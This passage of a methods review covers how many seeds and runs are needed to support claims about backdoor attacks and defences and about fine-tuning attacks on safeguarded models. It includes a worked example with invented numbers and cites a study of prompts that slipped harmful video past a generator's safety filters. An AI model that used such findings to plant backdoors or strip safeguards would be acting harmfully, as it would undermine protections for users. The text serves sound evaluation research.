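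A larger simulation found that even well over 20 seeds can be too few. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran eight reinforcement-learning algorithms on 14 tasks about 334,000 times each and treated the results as the truth. (This is Scott Jordan, not the Jordan who studied variance on CIFAR-10.) They then drew 1,000 small experiments of each size from these results. The 95% bootstrap intervals missed the true value too often unless there were at least 10, 50 or 100 seeds per algorithm and task, depending on how they weighted the tasks.

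Krishnamachari's rule of thumb sets a much lower threshold, favoring the t-interval over the bootstrap only below about eight runs, when the t-interval's assumptions are reasonable. One reason the thresholds differ is that Jordan and colleagues combined scores across tasks and corrected for 112 comparisons, which required extreme percentiles that the bootstrap estimates poorly. None of these thresholds applies exactly to an image classifier or a fine-tuned language model, but all three sources advise against the bootstrap for three or five seeds.

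Rank-based tests, which Krishnamachari recommends as the default, also do not assume normality. But with five matched pairs, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625, even if one method wins all five. Significance at the 5% level requires at least six pairs.

### Counting successes and failures

Some results are yes or no for each run, such as whether a backdoor installed or a defence removed it. An exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval suits these results because it uses the probabilities of the possible counts directly. For the 3 failed WaNet installations in 11 runs, the 95% interval for the true failure rate is about 6% to 61%. Three or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time if the rate were 6%, and three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time if it were 61%. A t-interval for the same data would start at −4%, although a failure rate can't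 be negative.

The observed rate of 27% is thus compatible with an attack that rarely fails and with one that fails more often than it works. If the true failure rate is $q$, the chance that none of $n$ runs fails is $(1-q)^n$. When no failures are observed, setting this chance to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper limit on $q$ of $1-0.05^{1/n}$.

| Runs, none of which failed | Highest plausible failure rate (%) |
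|---|---|
| 1 | 95 |
| 3 | 63 |
| 5 | 45 |
| 10 | 26 |
| 29 | 10 |
| 59 | 5 |

Ten successful runs in a row are still consistent with a method that fails one time in four. The test prompts within each run don't count as additional runs.

Comparisons between two success rates also need more than three runs per method. If method A succeeds in all three runs and method B in none, Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.10. With four runs per method, the same split gives 0.03.

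### Picking the best run

Averaging more runs gives a more precise estimate of a method's performance, but reporting only the best run overstates that performance, and the bias grows with the number of runs. If a method's scores are normally distributed across seeds, the best of $n$ independent runs exceeds the mean by the following amount on average.

| Runs tried | Expected lead of the best run over the mean |
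|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85$\sigma$ |
| 5 | 1.16$\sigma$ |
| 10 | 1.54$\sigma$ |
| 20 | 1.87$\sigma$ |
| 100 | 2.51$\sigma$ |

If scores have a standard deviation of 6 points across runs, the best of ten runs of a new method would score 9 points higher on average than one run of an equally good baseline. The same bias arises when a researcher tries ten small, equally good variants of a method and reports the best score. Retraining the chosen variant with fresh seeds gives an unbiased score.

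An attack's success rate rises in the same way when the researcher counts the best of $K$ independent tries. By the formula given earlier, $1-(1-p)^K$, an attack that succeeds on $p=5\%$ of single tries has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20. In *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that get harmful clips past a video generator's safety filters. They measured a success rate of 46.7% for 60 targets on the seed they had used to select the prompts, but 7.5% for 123 targets on fresh seeds. A best-of-$K$ rate is legitimate for an attacker who can make $K$ attempts and keep the one that works, provided the researcher states $K$, but it doesn't show how often the selected prompt will work again.

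Testing many differences creates a similar problem. If 20 independent comparisons of equally good methods are each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is also 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the differences declared significant.

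With few runs, the Bonferroni correction widens confidence intervals considerably. Eight defences form 28 pairs, so each pair is tested at the 0.0018 level. For paired differences, the half-width of each interval grows from 2.48$s$ to about 13.6$s$ with three runs, and from 0.72$s$ to about 1.4$s$ with ten. A researcher who can do only a few runs can avoid much of this widening by naming one main comparison in advance and treating the others as exploratory.

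### Why one run can refute a defence but not establish it

Many security claims are universal, meaning that a defence is supposed to hold against every attack within stated limits. One successful attack refutes such a claim, however many other attacks have failed. The attack counts only if the attacker stayed within the limits, the defence was running as its developers intended, and the judge was right to count the output as harmful. A second seed then helps to estimate how often the attack works, but it isn't needed to refute the claim.

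One failed attack doesn't establish that a model is robust, because another seed, a longer attack or a better one might succeed. In the first-seed results of Nguyen and colleagues, BECON's harmful score was 1.00 after a five-epoch attack but 50.21 after 50 epochs. They also attacked BECON by retraining all of the model's weights on 100 harmful examples. The scores stayed low, and they concluded that the model remains robust even to attackers who update every weight. But the score rose with each additional epoch, from 0.86 after one to 5.87 after five. These results suggest that BECON resists a small attack of this type, but the upward trend is a reason to test a longer one.

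Repeating a failed attack with more seeds puts an upper limit on how often it succeeds, as in the table of runs without a failure. After 59 independent attack runs without a success, a researcher can say with 95% confidence that the attack works on at most 5% of seeds. This limit applies only to that attack at that budget, and only to one defended model if all 59 runs attacked the same one.

One successful run shows that an attack can work, and one failed run refutes the claim that it always works. A single run cannot, however, test a claim about an average. If a defence is said to lower the attack success rate by 20 points on average, one successful attack is compatible with that, and testing the claim requires repeated runs with and without the defence.

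### When the worst run matters more than the mean

The worst run for the defender matters most when an attacker can easily try many seeds, recognise a success, and do lasting harm with it. These conditions usually hold for a model with published weights. The attacker can fine-tune it repeatedly in private, test each result and keep the most harmful version. A safeguard that resists four out of five attacks on average offers little protection against such an attacker.

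The mean is more useful than the worst result when each attempt takes substantial resources or can be detected, or when harm adds up over many separate attempts. A company that blocks a customer after one failed attack needs to know how often a first attempt succeeds. Someone who plants a backdoor in training data may get only one training run, so they care about the share of runs in which the backdoor installs. The mean is also better for comparing methods, because the worst result depends heavily on one run.

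The worst of a few runs understates how bad a run can be. If runs are independent and ties are impossible, each of $n+1$ runs is equally likely to be the worst, so the next run will be worse than all $n$ earlier ones with probability $1/(n+1)$. That probability is 25% after three runs and about 9% after ten.

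## How to design and report a comparison that supports its claim

The right design depends on what a claim generalises over. A claim about one released model needs repeated attacks on that model, while a claim about a training method needs repeated training runs with that method. The table matches four common claims to designs.

| Claim | What to repeat | When training or the attack stops | Main statistic | What would refute it |
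|---|---|---|---|---|
| This attack can work | Nothing; one complete attack is enough | At any point the attacker could choose | Attack success rate (ASR) in that run | An error in the run, such as an attack beyond its stated limits |
| This trained model resists this attack | The attack, with new seeds, on the same model | At the stated attack budget, ideally after ASR levels off | Number of successful attacks and the highest ASR | One successful attack within the limits |
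| Method A beats method B on average | Complete training runs of both methods | By the same rule for both, set beforehand | Mean difference with a 95% confidence interval | An interval entirely on B's side of zero |
| This defence holds in nearly every run | Training, defence and attack together | By a rule set beforehand, at the largest attack budget the claim covers | Number of failures, with an exact upper limit on the failure rate | More failures than the claim allows, such as three in ten for a claimed rate of 5% |

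Ten runs can refute the last claim but can't establish it, because ten runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. For the claim about averages, an interval that includes zero is inconclusive.

### Decisions before the main runs

The researcher first picks one main measure and the smallest difference in it that would matter in practice. Krishnamachari recommends fixing both before any results exist, along with a few secondary measures that the paper will report even if the results are unflattering. For a backdoor defence, the secondary measures must include clean accuracy, because a defence can lower ASR by ruining the network. An early version of Xu and colleagues' code for the pruning defence ANP left some networks at 10% accuracy, the same as random guessing on CIFAR-10, and their test for backdoor removal counted these as successes. They now also require accuracy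 to stay within 20 points of its value before the defence.

When a paper claims that a method performs as well as one that needs more compute, a non-significant difference doesn't support the claim. Krishnamachari instead suggests stating a margin beforehand, such as 2%, and checking that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it.

Checking that the seeds work is also worthwhile. Bouthillier and colleagues ran five seeds five times each for every source of randomness, and interrupted further runs after each epoch to see whether they resumed correctly. They found many bugs this way, and results on the image-segmentation task never repeated exactly. A check like this could have exposed the fault in the TAR safeguard's code, where different seeds could produce the same data order.

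A pilot then estimates how much the difference between the methods varies from run to run. Krishnamachari suggests about ten seeds, followed by a power calculation to set the number of main runs. The pilot should cover every method and dataset, since the spread can differ widely among them. In *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation*, Puetz, Brandt and colleagues (2026) trained one type of network with ten seeds on each of nine tasks that predict a physical quantity from sensor readings. They measured the average error, weighting every part of the target range equally. The 95% interval for the mean was about ±2% of its value on a battery-charge task and ±42% on a task called Monterey. Someone who ran a pilot on the battery task alone would have concluded that one seed was enough for both.

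Researchers can count pilot runs towards the main experiment if they state this in the plan beforehand and use the runs only to estimate the spread of results. If they used the runs to choose a method or setting, they should exclude them from the final estimate.

The plan also fixes either the number of epochs or the validation rule that selects a checkpoint. It gives each training length a learning-rate schedule that finishes by the end of training, and the last learning rate in the training log shows whether the schedule finished. Undertraining is easy to overlook. None of the 48 defence papers that Xu and colleagues read mentioned that some of BackdoorBench's networks were undertrained.

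The plan should also include rules for excluding runs. Krishnamachari warns against dropping a run because its result was unfavourable, and recommends reporting how many runs were dropped and why. If one method crashes more often than the other, that difference may itself be a result.

Xu and colleagues predicted in their written plan that WaNet's backdoor would install in at least three of five runs with 1% of the images poisoned. Most networks in that experiment ended up without a backdoor, so the researchers discarded the comparisons at 1% and counted all four of their predictions for the experiment as failed.

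### Running the comparison and reporting it

Each repeat should redo the poisoning, training and defence with new random choices. Reusing the defender's random choices can distort the result. Xu and colleagues estimated how much more a defence reduces accuracy in a poisoned image network than in a clean one. Their estimate fell from 1.05 points to 0.02 when they replaced a shared draw with independent ones.

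Before applying any defence, the researcher checks that the backdoor works in each network, for example that the attack success rate is at least 90%, and records the networks that fail this check. If the paper makes a claim about lost accuracy, the researcher also has to run the same defence on matching networks without a working backdoor. Krishnamachari adds that the runs should be in random order, so that one method's runs are not all done in the morning or on the cooler machine.

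A graph should show clean accuracy and ASR by epoch, with one thin line per run and a mark at the chosen checkpoint. Ten lines fit comfortably on one graph. Readers can then see a collapse like BAEVFL's that may not show in the final values. A defence that fine-tunes the network also has a stopping point, so it needs the same graph.

The paper should give every run's final value, as dots on a plot or in a table. Krishnamachari would put the size of the difference first, then its confidence interval and the conditions, and the significance test last. The interval should be for the difference itself, because the separate intervals for two methods can overlap even when the difference between them is clear.

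The conditions include the attack's budget and the defender's. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, fine-pruning a network with no backdoor lowered its accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points when the defender had all of it. Two papers that gave the defender different amounts of clean data could therefore report very different accuracy losses for the same defence.

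### Where the published proposals differ

| Proposal | What to repeat | Number of runs | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouthillier and colleagues | Training, with new data splits and as much other randomness as possible | 29 | Share of matched runs that A wins, with an interval |
| Krishnamachari | The independent unit, such as a seed, dataset or device | At least 10, preferably 30 | Difference between methods, with an interval |
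| Zhao and colleagues (BVBench) | Attacks across seeds and epochs; defences across seeds | No set number | Mean and variance of clean accuracy and ASR |
| Xu and colleagues (TARE) | Poisoning, training and defence, plus a control without a working backdoor | 11 in the main experiments, 5 in most others | Accuracy cost with an interval, and number of backdoors removed |

The proposals differ in how much they vary between runs. Bouthillier and colleagues redraw the training and test data for each run, because a claim about a method should hold for other samples of data. Xu and colleagues keep the dataset and training recipe fixed, which lets them trace an effect to one setting, the learning-rate schedule. Their design suits questions about cause, but its intervals omit the uncertainty from the choice of test images.

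Bouthillier et al. and Krishnamachari recommend comparing methods under matched conditions. But when Xu et al. trained poisoned networks and controls from the same seeds, the accuracies of the two sets were only weakly correlated (−0.27, −0.38 and 0.19 in three experiments), so matching didn't narrow their intervals. Applying two defences to copies of one poisoned network is a more reliable way to pair them.

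Bouthillier and colleagues prefer the share of runs won to the average difference. In their simulations, a rule that required an average lead of about two standard deviations over 50 runs missed about 90% of meaningful improvements, while their own test missed about 30%, with about 5% false positives. This is mainly an argument against a fixed threshold. As they point out, a t-test adjusts its threshold to the number of runs, so the simulations give no reason to avoid reporting a mean difference with a t-interval. The share of wins also does not show the size of the gain, because a method that wins every run by 0.1 points scores 100%.

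Only Zhao and colleagues ask researchers to report variation across epochs, which matters for attacks as unstable as BAEVFL. Their recipe would be stronger if it set a minimum number of seeds and asked for separate figures for variation across seeds and across epochs. In their main comparison of nine attacks, they report averages over target classes but no spread between seeds. Xu and colleagues' control is missing from the other three proposals.

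### An example with ten paired runs

Suppose a researcher wants to compare two defences, A and B, against one backdoor attack on CIFAR-10. All the numbers are invented. In the researcher's plan, the main measure is the attack success rate (ASR) after the defence, and the smallest difference that matters is 5 points. A may reduce clean accuracy by at most 1 point more than B does. The researcher will train networks for 100 epochs each, with a complete learning-rate schedule, until ten of them have an ASR of at least 90%, and will then apply both defences to copies of each of those ten.

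The networks from seeds 4 and 9 reach only 41% and 78%, so the researcher trains two more, from seeds 11 and 12.

| Seed | ASR before defence (%) | ASR after A (%) | ASR after B (%) | A's lead (points) | Clean accuracy, A minus B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 4 | 15 | 11 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 97 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 95 | 3 | 14 | 11 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 98 | 12 | 24 | 12 | −0.9 |
| 6 | 96 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 0.2 |
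| 7 | 94 | 6 | 21 | 15 | −0.3 |
| 8 | 98 | 31 | 27 | −4 | −1.2 |
| 10 | 97 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 0.0 |
| 11 | 93 | 8 | 11 | 3 | −0.5 |
| 12 | 96 | 5 | 19 | 14 | −0.2 |

A's lead averages 8.3 points, with a standard deviation of 6.0, so the 95% interval is

$$8.3\pm2.26\times\frac{6.0}{\sqrt{10}}=8.3\pm4.3,$$

or 4.0 to 12.6 points. The same calculation for clean accuracy gives −0.4 points, with an interval of −0.7 to −0.1. The researcher can write:

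"Against this attack on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was on average 8.3 points lower with defence A than with defence B (95% interval 4.0 to 12.6; ten networks with different seeds, after excluding two failed installations). Defence A reduced clean accuracy by 0.4 points more than defence B did (0.1 to 0.7), which is within the 1-point margin set beforehand."

The data do not show that A's lead is at least 5 points, because the interval extends down to 4.0. They also do not show that A is reliable, because it left one network with an ASR of 31%. If the plan had defined success as an ASR of 10% or less, A would have succeeded on eight of ten networks, and the exact 95% interval for its success rate would run from 44% to 97%.

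A researcher who had trained only the network from seed 8 would have reported B ahead by 4 points. Pairing helps here because that network was hard for both defences. Treating the two columns as unrelated would give a wider interval, from 1.5 to 15.1 points.

A also wins under Bouthillier and colleagues' criterion. They call a result significant if the lower limit of the bootstrap interval for a method's share of wins is above 50%, and meaningful if the upper limit is above 75%. A beats B on nine of ten networks, and its interval runs from 70% to 100%. But the lower limit is below 75%, so A might beat B on fewer than three networks out of four. Ten runs are also far fewer than the 29 that Bouthillier and colleagues recommend.

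### Getting more from a limited budget

If the mean and spread stayed the same, about 16 networks would be enough to show a lead of at least 5 points. But the researcher shouldn't simply add six networks just because the first interval fell slightly short. Testing at the 5% level after ten runs and again after twenty raises the chance of a false positive to about 8%, and further tests raise it more.

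The plan can allow for extra runs by splitting the 5% between the two tests. In the example, the researcher would use a 97.5% interval after ten networks. That interval is 3.2 to 13.4 points, which excludes zero, so the experiment would stop there if the only question were whether A is better.

When there are many methods to compare, one run of each can serve as an initial screen. Testing eight defences once each and then the best two on ten new networks takes 28 defence runs, whereas testing all eight ten times takes 80. The final estimate should use only the new networks.

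A single run per method is a crude way to screen methods. If one method is 5 points better than another on average and each has a standard deviation of 6 points across seeds, comparing one run of each ranks them wrongly about 28% of the time. It is safer to drop only methods that trail by a wide margin, such as 14 points. If two methods are equally good, a given one trails the other by at least that much about 5% of the time. The screen should also use the full training length, or it may discard methods that learn slowly but finish well.

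After the screen, researchers should repeat the comparisons on which the paper's conclusion depends, including those the new method won. For a claim about averages, it is usually better to run more seeds on fewer settings than three seeds on many, because with three seeds researchers can reliably detect only large differences. They should choose the settings beforehand and keep some where the method might fail. Krishnamachari notes that changing one factor at a time can miss a weakness that appears only when two factors combine.

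Reusing trained networks saves training time. The ten poisoned networks in the example could be used to test a third defence without any new training, and one set of clean networks can act as a control for several attacks that use the same recipe. Xu and colleagues tested such shared controls. For fine-tuning, fine-pruning and two other defences, using a separately trained clean network instead of the matched control changed the result by 0.12 to 0.68 points on average. For four less stable defences, the change was 1.58 to 6.79 points, so a single shared control would be too imprecise. They suggest first running the defence on two or three clean networks to see how much the results vary.

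Some of these experiments need only modest compute. Xu and colleagues logged at least 328 GPU-hours for their BackdoorBench experiments, or about two weeks on one GPU. Running the same number of repeats with a large language model would take too much compute to be practical.

### What to write after one run

If the budget allows only one run, researchers should describe the result of that run: "One network, trained for 100 epochs from seed 1, had an ASR of 4% after defence A and 15% after defence B." They can add an interval that accounts for the limited number of test images, as long as they say that it applies to this network. They should also say whether they tried other seeds. Words such as "outperforms" or "consistently" imply a claim about the method, which one run can't support. If a single attack fails, researchers should report that "the attack did not succeed in one run" rather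 than call the defence robust.

One trained model is enough when the claim is about that model. Bouthillier and colleagues note that their framework does not apply to finished models, such as those a company offers through an online service, because the researcher can vary only the test data. Someone testing the security of such a model should also vary the attack, but doesn't need to know how another training run would have turned out.

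### More datasets or more seeds

There is a good argument for spending runs on new datasets instead of new seeds. Suppose A's true lead over B varies between datasets with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and the measured lead on any one dataset varies between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. With $D$ datasets and $n$ paired runs on each, the average lead has the variance

$$\frac{\tau^2}{D}+\frac{\sigma^2}{Dn}.$$

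If the total number of runs $Dn$ is fixed, adding datasets shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged. The table shows three ways to divide 30 paired runs when $\tau$ is 8 points and $\sigma$ is 6 points.

| Datasets | Seeds per dataset | SD of the average lead (points) | SD of the lead on one dataset (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 3 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 1 | 1.8 | 6.0 |

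Published results suggest that differences between datasets can be this large or larger. On Zhao and colleagues' Satellite dataset, the attack BackSplitVFL averaged an ASR of 100% and LFBA 21%. On NUSWIDE, LFBA was ahead of BackSplitVFL, 98% to 82%. Some of this difference may be seed noise, but running more seeds on Satellite could not have shown how the attacks would perform on NUSWIDE.

The training recipe can matter as much as the dataset. Xu and colleagues ran the same attack and fine-tuning defence on CIFAR-10 in BackdoorBench and in their own code, which trained the poisoned network for fewer epochs at a higher learning rate. Fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all 11 networks in BackdoorBench but from only 1 of 8 in their own code, so repeats with either recipe alone would have looked conclusive.

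Narrow testing is common in other fields too. Puetz and colleagues reviewed fifteen methods for predicting quantities whose extreme values are rare. Fourteen of the papers used image data and only three used time series, each with a different dataset. Puetz and colleagues treated this as a separate gap from the lack of repeated seeds, and addressed both by running experiments on nine datasets with ten seeds each.

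A comparison on many datasets with one seed each can support a claim about A's average lead across datasets of that kind. Each dataset contributes one difference, and the interval across datasets includes the seed noise. This works only if the researcher trains the models separately for each dataset and the datasets are reasonably representative. The comparison can't show which datasets A wins on, or how often a method fails on any one of them. For example, a WaNet-like attack that fails in a quarter of runs on every dataset would look the same as one that always fails on a quarter of the datasets.

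A comparison across datasets needs more datasets than most papers use. Bouthillier and colleagues put the usual number at three to five, which is too few for a test across datasets to have much power. For such cases they discuss accepting a method only if it improves on every dataset after a correction for multiple comparisons. This requires a clear result on each dataset, and therefore several seeds on each. A company that will deploy a defence on only one kind of data doesn't need an average over other kinds, and should use all its runs on the kind it has.
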